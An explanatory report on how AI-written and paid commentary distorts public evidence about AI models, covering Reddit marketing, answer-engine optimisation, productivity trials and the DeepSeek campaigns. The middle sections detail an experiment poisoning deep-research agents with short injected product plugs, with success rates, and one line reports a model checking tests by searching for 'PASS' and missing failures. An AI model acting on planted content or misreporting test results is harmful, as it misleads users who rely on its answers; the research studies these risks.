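# Synthetic Commentary and the Public Evidence on What AI Models Can Do

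## What public commentary tells us about AI models

Public commentary on AI models means the posts, comments, reviews and personal accounts in which people say what a model did for them. It appears on forums such as Reddit and Hacker News, on X and YouTube, and on blogs and review sites, often within hours of a release. People who need a quick view of a new model read it alongside benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of test tasks. AI systems now write part of this commentary, and fake or paid accounts post part of it. How much this matters depends on how informative the honest commentary was.

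OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the next day, GYIBB's *GPT-6 Astra Review (2026)* had given the model 8.5 out of 10, with "high" confidence. GYIBB is a site that compiles other people's comments into a score. It based this one on 115 comments, mostly from Hacker News, YouTube and Lemmy, a forum network similar to Reddit. The rating is odd because the site gave a separate score only for users, which was 5.5, and classed every comment as neutral. The verdict appeared next to an Amazon affiliate link and a ready-made sentence for citing it.

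When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, most paying ChatGPT users could not yet use it. According to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a small site critical of the industry, OpenAI gave enterprise and security partners access first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 4 September for a "messy" rollout. It is unclear how many of the 115 commenters had used Astra, but some of their comments were still useful. Several objected to a chart that showed an older OpenAI model scoring 7.8% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They said it scored closer to 30% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test), which readers can check.

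Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) takes its title from a verdict posted on Hacker News within about a day. Other users defended the new release. A much more informative complaint in the same batch was that one of Anthropic's Opus models had run a suite of software tests, searched the output for the word "PASS", and missed the tests that failed.

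### Who reads it, and for what

Reporters use public commentary as evidence of what new models can do. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), published the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, relied largely on posts from X. One company head called GPT-5.6 the best model he had ever used. The investor Matt Shumer found Anthropic's Fable "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried. Axios added that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees and that independent review was limited.

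Analysts and forecasters have the same problem in the weeks before anyone has run a proper test. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, the widely read commentator Zvi Mowshowitz set out OpenAI's official pitch for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of that model, but his practical advice was to send identical queries to rival models and see what works. Buyers often want a more personal recommendation. In *Claude Code*, a thread from early 2026 on the Python programming language's forum, a programmer wary of AI tools tried OpenAI's coding agent Codex after some reassurance from a trusted member, and began by having it list the contents of an empty folder. Another participant had mainly used the free tools on GitHub, suspected that these were the lowest grade available, and admitted that they had probably left an unfairly poor impression. Two people arguing over "AI coding tools" may therefore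 be thinking of quite different products.

Officials sometimes have better evidence than reporters do. Axios reported that the US government was assessing GPT-5.6's cybersecurity capabilities before its public release. An agency without such access has much the same evidence as a reporter.

Benchmarks don't give any of these readers all the evidence they need. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared the main kinds of evidence in its report on a survey of technical workers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they may overstate what a model achieves in ordinary use, and they tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade. Controlled trials are closer to real work but expensive. Surveys are cheap and broad, although respondents have trouble with complicated quantitative questions. Public commentary is something like a survey that nobody designed. It appears first,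 is free to read, and covers whatever people happened to be doing that week, including work that would be hard to turn into a benchmark. For example, in *Vibe Check*, a review for the publisher Every, Parrott (2026) described a month in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept a colleague's inbox empty, tracked decisions scattered across meetings and chat, and helped take a marketing campaign from first idea to landing page.

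There is also a lot of public commentary. *Claude* (2026), a University of Wisconsin course report, counted about 114,000 authors, apparently in the United States, who posted about Anthropic's Claude between January 2024 and August 2026. They averaged 2.25 posts each, or roughly a quarter of a million in total. Software classed 46% of the posts as positive and 23% as negative. The same software repeatedly mistook Google's Gemini for a cryptocurrency exchange. The report stresses that the percentages describe posts and do not represent users as a whole, because the authors chose to post and words like "founder", "engineer" and "investor" are common in their profiles.

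### Who posted, what wrote the text, and whether the claim is true

Arguments about fake posts tend to run these three questions together. The terms below keep them apart; the examples and their numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public commentary | Posts, comments, reviews and personal accounts in which people say what an AI model did for them | A forum comment that a model abandoned its own plan halfway through a coding job |
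| Synthetic commentary | Public commentary whose text an AI system wrote wholly or mainly, whoever posted it and whether or not it is true | A chatbot writes a five-star review of a coding tool, and an account posts it |
| AI-assisted post | A post that reports a real person's experience, worded partly by AI | A Korean engineer has a chatbot smooth the English of her bug report |
| Astroturfing | Making a paid or coordinated campaign look like the independent opinion of many people, with or without AI | An agency pays 30 people to recommend one product as if each had found it alone |
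| Contamination rate | The share of reports in a sample that do not come from a real, independent user's experience | Fake accounts and company staff wrote 40 of 200 posts: 20% |
| Hit rate | The share of AI-written texts that a reader or detector correctly flags | A detector flags 40 of 50 AI-written posts: 80% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of human-written texts that a reader or detector wrongly flags as AI-written | The same detector flags 6 of 150 human-written posts: 4% |

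A detector is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Even a perfect detector would not measure contamination. Of the 200 posts in the table, AI wrote 50. Suppose that 30 of those came from fake accounts and 20 from real users who had a chatbot write up their experiences, and that company staff typed ten other posts by hand. Filtering the posts with a perfect detector would remove the 20 honest reports along with the 30 fakes and leave the ten staff posts in place. Contamination would fall from 20% to about 7%.

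The employees Axios noticed belong in the contaminated category of that count. They may have been sincere, but they were not independent users.

Whether a report is true is another separate question. The table below sorts reports by truth and authorship. The top row describes the kinds of report that appear in the two cases that follow, and the bottom row is hypothetical.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
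|---|---|---|
| A real user wrote the post | In late August 2025 a user complains that Claude put Thai characters into an English answer | A developer reports that AI saved time on a job that it in fact lengthened |
| An AI system wrote it for a fake account | An automated account repeats the complaint about Thai characters | An automated account praises a model for a program that the model never wrote |

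A post can therefore still be true after its account is exposed as a bot, but it no longer counts as evidence. The automated account in the bottom left has had no experience with Claude, so although its complaint is true, it doesn't add to the number of people who saw Thai characters.

### Complaints with real faults behind them

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude had got worse, and by early September the complaints had spread across Reddit, X and YouTube. They ranged from remarks as vague as "significantly dumber" to detailed bug reports. After The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, asked Anthropic about them, the company confirmed technical bugs and opened a deeper investigation. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in mid-September, traced the problems to three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

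The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version able to take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request probably went to the same wrong server. Two colleagues could therefore give honest but conflicting reports, because one had problems all afternoon and the other noticed none.

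A second fault, from 25 August, made some servers pick words that rarely fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The third, subtler fault came from an approximate search that some servers used to find likely next words quickly. Claude computes a probability for each possible next word and draws at random from the likely ones, but under certain conditions the search missed the most probable word. A patch from December 2024 had been hiding the flaw, and engineers removed the patch in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

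Anthropic confirmed the faults in stages. It first admitted that its model Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August, as the developer Simon Willison recorded. It did not acknowledge the oldest fault until 9 September, five weeks after the fault began and five days after the company deployed a fix (Willison, 2025). It closed the incident in its public log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), on 17 September.

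Anthropic's own tests had missed all this. Its engineers gave several reasons: Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely moved; privacy rules limited which conversations staff could open; and three faults with different symptoms on different platforms looked like random variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. User reports eventually contributed to the repair, as engineers fixed the third fault for the model Opus 3 after noticing complaints that matched it.

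The users who complained were right that something was wrong, and they noticed it before the company's tests detected it. They were less accurate about the cause. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand, and if that is true, users who suspected deliberate throttling were mistaking accidental faults for a policy. Some of the early complaints probably had nothing to do with any fault, since only 0.8% of requests to one model were being misrouted at the time. A company that searches a system this complicated for bugs will usually find a few, so finding some is weaker confirmation of the complaints than it seems. The Thai characters are better evidence because the symptom matches the fault.

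Much the same thing happened again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users with wildly different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, each a change to the product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
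- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the instruction went on 20 April.

Once again the company found the early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. About seven weeks passed between the first change and the public explanation. Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints reflected real problems, but that the models themselves were not to blame. The second point matters to anyone reading such threads for capability claims, or statements about what a model can or cannot do. Many people were right that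 Claude Code worked worse for them than it had in February, but the model itself had not got worse. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

Anthropic particularly thanked the users who had sent feedback through the tool or "posted specific, reproducible examples online". A verdict like "absolutely horrendous" would have given its engineers very little useful information.

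### Developers who felt faster

To tell that an AI tool has saved an hour, users have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, which is much harder than noticing Thai characters in an English answer. Public commentary is full of claims about time saved, and they held up poorly in the best-known test.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects which they knew well, with five years' experience of them on average. The developers listed their tasks first and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Where it was, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which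 were leading models at the time. The pay was $150 an hour. The quantity of interest was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce their task times by about 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced them by 20%. After adjustment for task difficulty, their logged times were 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

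The same people supplied both numbers. They logged their hours task by task, with screen recordings as a check, and their overall impression did not match the logs. Their forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, so they were not poor judges of their work in general, but they misjudged the tool's contribution. The recordings offer a partial explanation. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. Time spent that way may feel shorter. Becker and colleagues did not establish why the developers misjudged the tool's contribution, and they found evidence for five of the 21 possible causes of the slowdown they examined.

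They also warned against generalising, because the participants knew their projects intimately and the projects were huge and had strict standards. Newcomers to a small codebase might well have saved time. One participant, Domenic Denicola, later published an account of his tasks on a project that rebuilds most of a web browser in JavaScript.

The slowdown found in that trial is out of date, because the models are several generations old and METR's later work suggests a speed-up. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, the estimated change in task time was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new recruits it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought a real speed-up likely, and probably a larger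 one than these figures show, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% admitted holding back tasks that they did not want to do without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, probably made this worse. The trial therefore had too few of the keenest AI users. Forums probably have the opposite problem, since people with strong feelings are the ones who post.

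Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile gone up. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the value of their work, depending on the wording. The typical respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, which falls within the period of the first trial. The trial's result casts some doubt on that recollection but doesn't flatly contradict it, because the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

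None of these people were lying or working for a vendor, and no AI wrote their answers. Even an honest thread about a new model has this much error in it, though it can still reveal a fault that the maker's own tests miss. Fake commentary adds more error and can also make threads less reliable for finding such faults. Anthropic investigated in August 2025 because complaints persisted and grew more frequent, a pattern that anyone with enough fake accounts can produce. A reproducible example is harder to fake, because an engineer can run it.

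## How synthetic posts are produced and passed on

Several kinds of people have reasons to keep a stock of fake accounts. The motive behind a post affects how much it distorts the evidence. Paid praise biases the evidence in one direction, while an honest user's bug report does hardly any harm when a chatbot has tidied it up.

### Who makes the posts

Covert marketers are the easiest to document because they advertise their services. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, apparently from 2024, describes ReplyGuy, a service that offered to have an AI mention a customer's product in Reddit and Twitter conversations, using the service's own pool of accounts. Reddit had already banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder showed off as examples. Newer firms sell similar services. RedRover promises "an army of agents" that publishes blog articles and Reddit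 posts, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. eMarketer's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that another firm, Just Reddit Agency, charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand. If the lowest price buys 35 mentions, each one costs about $71. In June 2026, the moderators of a forum about subscription software banned promotional posts because marketing campaigns had flooded it.

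A planted recommendation adds to the number of favourable reports without reflecting anyone's experience. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that companies also post openly, with Sonos, GM and Spotify answering customers and correcting errors on Reddit under their own names. Those posts aren't independent either, but readers can see who wrote them and discount them.

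Marketers "warm up" some accounts for months by posting on unrelated subjects before using them for promotion. Old accounts with good reputations are also bought and sold. Both practices make an account's age and history a weaker sign that a real person is behind it. Marketers building an account's history may well use it to comment on whatever is popular that week, including a new AI model, even if they aren't promoting anything in those comments. The comments probably repeat the prevailing opinion, which is a safe way to collect upvotes, so a thread can look more unanimous than its real users are.

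State-linked accounts have also promoted AI products, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. Operations like this often amplify what other people have written. When they do, the original report may be genuine but look more popular than it is.

Autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to classify by motive. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions several reports of such agents quietly contributing to Reddit and Wikipedia. An agent's operator may have chosen the forum without choosing any particular claim, so there may be no one who could say where a statement came from. Academic curiosity can also lead to synthetic posts. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) recalls that in 2025 Reddit users found out that University of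 Zurich researchers had been experimenting on them with AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a debate forum. Such commentary describes experiences that nobody had, except when an agent really did run a model on a task and posts the log, since other people can repeat the run.

Some ordinary users ask a chatbot to word an honest opinion. Their posts don't count as contamination, but the chatbot can remove an unusual detail that would have let an engineer recognise the fault, or add a plausible one that the user never mentioned. The larger risk is that somebody removes the post. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, quotes a forum moderator who had learned to spot planted posts mostly by pattern recognition and worried about becoming "punitive" towards people who meant no harm.

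### How votes and replies lift a post

A post's score on Reddit is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and posts with higher scores appear higher up. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested how much a single vote matters in an experiment on the live site. Every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It recorded each post's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

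One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about a quarter more likely to reach 2,000 points. One downvote lowered a post's final score by about 5%. An extra upvote did not reliably raise a comment's final score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. This is a problem for threads about AI models, where the most useful report is often a comment halfway down the page. Someone with a few spare accounts may find it easier to bury an honest complaint than to promote false praise. The averages come from very skewed data, because a few posts collect enormous scores, and Reddit has changed its systems since the data were collected.

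Replies also help posts spread. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, studied r/popular, a front page that shows every visitor the same posts in the same order. They captured it every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023 and followed 10,000 posts. Among posts that had been on similar paths, those with more comments in the past ten minutes stayed on the page longer and climbed, which then brought more comments. The comments don't have to be friendly, so 100 replies saying that a review is obviously fake could also help it spread. Most discussion of AI models happens in smaller forums, where the effect may be weaker.

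Reddit reported on 6 July 2026 that its automated systems caught about 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in the first quarter. According to Engadget, they also blocked 23 million views of spam and revoked close to two million inauthentic votes daily. Reddit has more than 120 million daily users (Fortune, 2026), so that is roughly one revoked vote for every 60 users. The company also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but press accounts disagree about the baseline. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star, gives the same quarter a year earlier, while Engadget gives the previous three months.

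These figures count only the spam that Reddit caught, and they include spam of every kind, whether written by people or machines, so they can't be converted into a contamination rate for threads about AI. The trend is also hard to interpret, because Reddit attributed the rise in detections mainly to better tools rather than to more spam. PPC Land (2026) reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had given the same daily figures in June and conceded that automated text is harder to tell from human writing than it was when the site began in 2005. Volunteer community moderators still made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025. Reddit has also begun to make suspicious automated accounts prove that a human is behind them.

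Chatbots can cite a synthetic post before the platform removes it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM works to get brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. She responded by continuing to produce new ones.

### Writing for the chatbot

Ahmed works in answer engine optimisation, which means planting or shaping web text so that chatbots and AI search repeat it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, the older business of getting a page near the top of Google's results. The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* explains that practitioners run test questions, study the answers and recommend changes. Much of this work is harmless, such as when a manufacturer publishes fuller specifications. Reddit attracts covert optimisation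 because chatbots draw on it and anyone can post there. Google and OpenAI signed licensing deals for Reddit's content in 2024.

The best-documented case concerns r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs. In late May 2026 its moderators stopped accepting separate posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a loosely regulated class of compounds that people inject for muscle growth or weight loss. They moved those subjects into weekly group threads. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported on 3 June that they did this because sellers had been using the forum to steer chatbots' answers.

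The moderators were fairly relaxed about brands that simply recommended themselves, but a slower method alarmed them. Somebody would ask a broad question that many people had opinions about, such as whether the enthusiasm for vitamin D was justified. Real members would reply in large numbers, which made the thread more likely to be picked up by AI search, and brand names would then appear among the replies as if by chance. Some of the accounts belonged to real people whom the brands paid. In another thread, somebody posted cholesterol readings from a health app and asked for advice, then added a link to the app after the replies had built up. According to a moderator interviewed for 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the app's makers were probably behind the thread and had used bots for some of the comments.

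Most participants in threads like these are real people giving their honest opinions about vitamin D, and the contamination is in the few comments that name a product. The moderators' response also harmed honest users, who could no longer start threads about their own experience with peptides.

The evidence comes mainly from the moderators, who can see more than ordinary readers but still had to infer who had paid for what. They also had not measured whether the planted comments changed any chatbot's answers. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured something close to this effect.

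### The 13-word experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch, dating apps and how to cancel a Comcast subscription.

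The agents phrased their searches differently each time but kept finding the same few Reddit threads and YouTube videos. One video came up for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker may therefore only need to post on a page that turns up for most questions on a subject, without guessing what a user will ask.

For each topic and agent, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often. They invented something to promote and had GPT-4o-mini write a plug for it, which they cut to about 13 words. One of these plugs recommended Sol Azteca, a made-up restaurant near Austin, Texas. They did not post any of this online. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine, and whenever the chosen page appeared in the results it added the plug to the end of the short extract that the agent received. If the page did not come up, nothing happened.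 The chance that a report named the invented product was therefore

P(named) = P(page came up) × P(named, given that the page came up)

| Agent | Page came up | Invented product named, all runs | Named when the page came up | Same, product comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 14.3% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% | page never came up |

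The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38–51%, which is the fourth column. Across all runs the rate was 22–37%, which is still remarkable for one sentence about something that does not exist. Success varied widely by topic. When the page came up, Co-STORM recommended an invented brunch spot 89% of the time, but for an invented cryptocurrency the rate was between 0% and 30% across the three agents. No topic in the experiment concerned AI models. The last column is probably the closest to a question about which AI model to use, and its rates are much lower.

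Some design choices helped the attacker. The extracts were only about 25 words long, so a 13-word addition made up around a third of what the agent saw from that page. On the real web, a moderator might delete a new comment before a search engine picks it up, or the search engine might leave it out of its extract. The researchers also chose their pages by watching the agents' searches, which an outsider would have to approximate. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, several generations behind what people now use, and newer models may be less likely to rely on a lone recommendation.

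Other choices made the attack harder. The plug always went at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. In a further test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, with a longer plug of about 130 words at the bottom of three pages per topic. The plugs made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet the invented product still appeared in 18–31% of all reports. After the r/biohackers moderators and others described real attacks, the researchers also tried 460 questions adapted from supplement forums on one agent, Co-STORM, which recommended a non-existent compound in 46 of its reports (10%).

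The researchers counted citations in the commercial products' reports rather than attack the products, which would have meant putting false text on the live web. User-written pages supplied 623 of the 5,157 citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, about 12%, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, although an agent can read a page without citing it.

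None of the defences the researchers tried was very satisfying. Blocking user-written sites altogether stopped the attack, and an automated grader scored the resulting reports almost as highly as before (4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30), but the researchers suspected that the score did not reflect the loss of other users' first-hand experience. Filters that look for unnatural text made things worse, because the plugs were more fluent than the genuine comments around them. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the people who moderate Reddit and Wikipedia. If he is right, the accuracy of a chatbot's advice depends partly on how much time volunteer moderators have.

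### Asking a chatbot which model is best

Somebody choosing between AI models may well ask one of them which to choose. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited how popular chatbots answer similar questions about physical products. They submitted 117 questions written by real users, three times each, from Dutch internet addresses in early September 2026.

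When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", 79% of the time. Gemini did so in 7% of cases and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in 2%. A recommendation that began as a stranger's forum comment can therefore be presented to the user as the assistant's own opinion. ChatGPT's recommendations also varied when it was asked the same question again. On average, two answers had only about 18% of their products in common, although the true figure is somewhat higher because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

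The share of this advice that comes from forums varies by service. Among answers that showed any sources, Reddit appeared in 35% of AI Overviews and 8% of Gemini's answers. ChatGPT mostly showed technology review sites, which may have been a recent change. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported data from the tracking firm Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% by mid-August. Promptwatch called the size of the drop provisional and could not rule out a fault in its data. It measured smaller falls for Google, of 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

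ChatGPT's preference for review sites doesn't fully protect it from planted comments. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions through OpenAI's API, the search step returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the rest contributed. Some reviews also draw on forum comments, as GYIBB's review of GPT-6 Astra did.

This process can then reinforce itself. Suppose a planted comment calls some model the best for spreadsheets. Ten people ask a chatbot which model handles spreadsheets best, and it recommends that model to three of them. Two of the three later repeat the recommendation on a forum, in good faith and in their own words. A reader now finds recommendations from three accounts, two of which belong to real people with long posting histories, but none of the three has used the model for spreadsheets. The chatbot's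 next search finds all three comments. There is some evidence for each step in the case of restaurants, supplements or phones. The full cycle is an inference for AI models, and how often it happens is unknown.

### From the forum to the newsroom

In early January 2026, a new Reddit account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession. The author claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food-delivery company. He said the company slowed down ordinary orders to make its priority service look faster, and gave drivers a "desperation score" so that it could offer the neediest ones the worst-paid jobs. The post received 86,000 upvotes and reached Reddit's front page. A screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

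Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, wanted the story and contacted the author, as he describes in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the author sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper. The paper was marked confidential, was full of charts and formulas, and appeared to describe the scoring system. Newton admits that it fooled him at first, because it looked like many AI papers he had read and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

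Newton's doubts grew from small details. The paper supported every accusation in the original post, including ones that did not belong in a document about software design. The author made spelling mistakes in conversation that he had not made in the post, and he could not suggest any colleague for Newton to talk to. Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect the invisible watermark Google puts in its AI images. The check indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the badge image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company reviewed the paper and found many mistakes.

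Newton never learned who the author was. The watermark revealed what had made the badge only because the forger had used Google's tool. It is less clear how the post was written. Its English was much better than the English in the author's replies, which is consistent with a chatbot's help but doesn't prove it. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the accusations, and no evidence was left to support them once the badge and the paper had been discredited. The accusations had seemed plausible partly because DoorDash had once kept drivers' tips and Uber had run a secret system for avoiding regulators.

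A long technical document used to be some evidence of good faith, because few people would spend weeks writing one to trick a reporter. Newton points out that AI can now produce one in minutes. Even a fake that a reporter catches takes time away from real leads, and the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis told Newton that Russian influence operations distract newsrooms this way on purpose. Anyone who receives a detailed private "evaluation" of an unreleased AI model faces the same problems, since the sender can add length and formulas with little effort.

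This hoax got no further than a reporter's inbox, but claims about AI models are often passed on more easily. The same issue of Platformer carried an item about the excitement over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, drawn largely from enthusiastic posts on X. The economist Alex Imas, for example, had written that the model did 24 to 48 hours of work in 20 minutes. These were real people posting under their own names, and there is no reason to think that AI wrote their posts. But the item repeated estimates of time saved, which METR's first trial had found very unreliable, and reported no check on any of them. Reporters probably check accusations more carefully than praise, because a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit. That would help planted praise for a model get passed on, provided that it came from an account with a believable name.

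### Consultations and briefings

Synthetic text can reach officials more directly through public consultations, because the agencies that run them invite submissions from anyone. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this on a US government website that was taking comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. He used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and a bot to submit them. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the site received. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and asked it to disregard the comments.

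His experiment showed that the website would accept the comments, but not that officials would have relied on them. American agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in a consultation rather than count votes, so a thousand rewordings of one opinion should in principle add little. Invented first-hand experience could do more damage, because an official can't check a factual claim such as "this tool misread 12 of our 200 patient files" by reasoning alone.

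Neither the Medicaid experiment nor the delivery hoax was about what AI models can do. Synthetic posts on that subject may be more likely to reach a forecast or ministerial briefing through the research agent that a busy analyst uses to find out what people are saying about a new release. The agent would search the same forums that the marketers write for and return the planted comments in a tidy report with citations.

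## Documented campaigns to promote AI products

Anyone with a few thousand dollars could buy favourable posts about an AI model. People on forums regularly accuse AI companies of doing so, but proof is much rarer. Each case raises four questions: whether the accounts were fake or coordinated, whether an AI wrote the text, whether the claim about the product was false, and whether the posts changed anyone's judgement. None of the better-known cases from 2025 and 2026 gets a clear yes on all four.

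### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By 27 January, its free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost $593 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company on Wall Street. Two firms that track online campaigns then reported that some of the excitement came from accounts with ulterior motives.

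Graphika's *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* attributes part of the online promotion of DeepSeek to "Chinese state, state-linked, and pro-China actors". These included diplomats, embassies and state media, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. They used X, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese services Toutiao and Weibo to spread press coverage of the launch and the idea that DeepSeek threatened American dominance in AI.

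An embassy that praises a Chinese company under its own name is acting openly, and readers can discount what it posts. The clearest sign of covert activity was one YouTube video, on a channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a coordinated network of at least 30 channels that Australian researchers had identified in 2023. Graphika's intelligence chief, Jack Stubbs, told Reuters that Chinese state-linked actors had been among the first to use AI to expand their operations. He was describing their general practice, and Graphika did not report that AI had written the DeepSeek posts.

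Cyabra, which sells software for detecting fake accounts, examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February and judged 3,388 of them fake, or about 8%. Most of those were active on X, where Cyabra put the fake share at 15%, double what it called the usual rate. Many of the fake profiles shared the same pictures, posted at the same moment and pasted identical comments. They also replied to popular posts by real users, including one with more than 480,000 views.

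Shared pictures and simultaneous posting are decent evidence of coordination. Cyabra's numbers are harder to trust because it reports them inconsistently. It gives the 15% once as a share of profiles and once as a share of engagement, which can differ widely. It also attributes 2,158 posts to the fake profiles in one place, but elsewhere says they posted that many on 3 February alone. If 2,158 was the total, the average fake profile posted less than once in two weeks.

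Cyabra's analysis, which ends with an invitation to contact its sales team, does not explain how it identified fake profiles or how often it gets this wrong. If its method wrongly flagged 4% of genuine profiles, about 1,600 of the 3,388 it called fake would belong to real people. Its baseline is also doubtful. Sceptical readers objected that spam accounts flock to anything popular, so the fair comparison is with other subjects that were trending that fortnight, which Cyabra does not provide. Cyabra's own findings partly support this objection, because it saw separate networks use the DeepSeek hashtag to sell crypto tokens and to promote a competitor, PublicAI. Cyabra also emphasises that 44.7% of the fake accounts dated from 2024, but does not give the figure for genuine ones.

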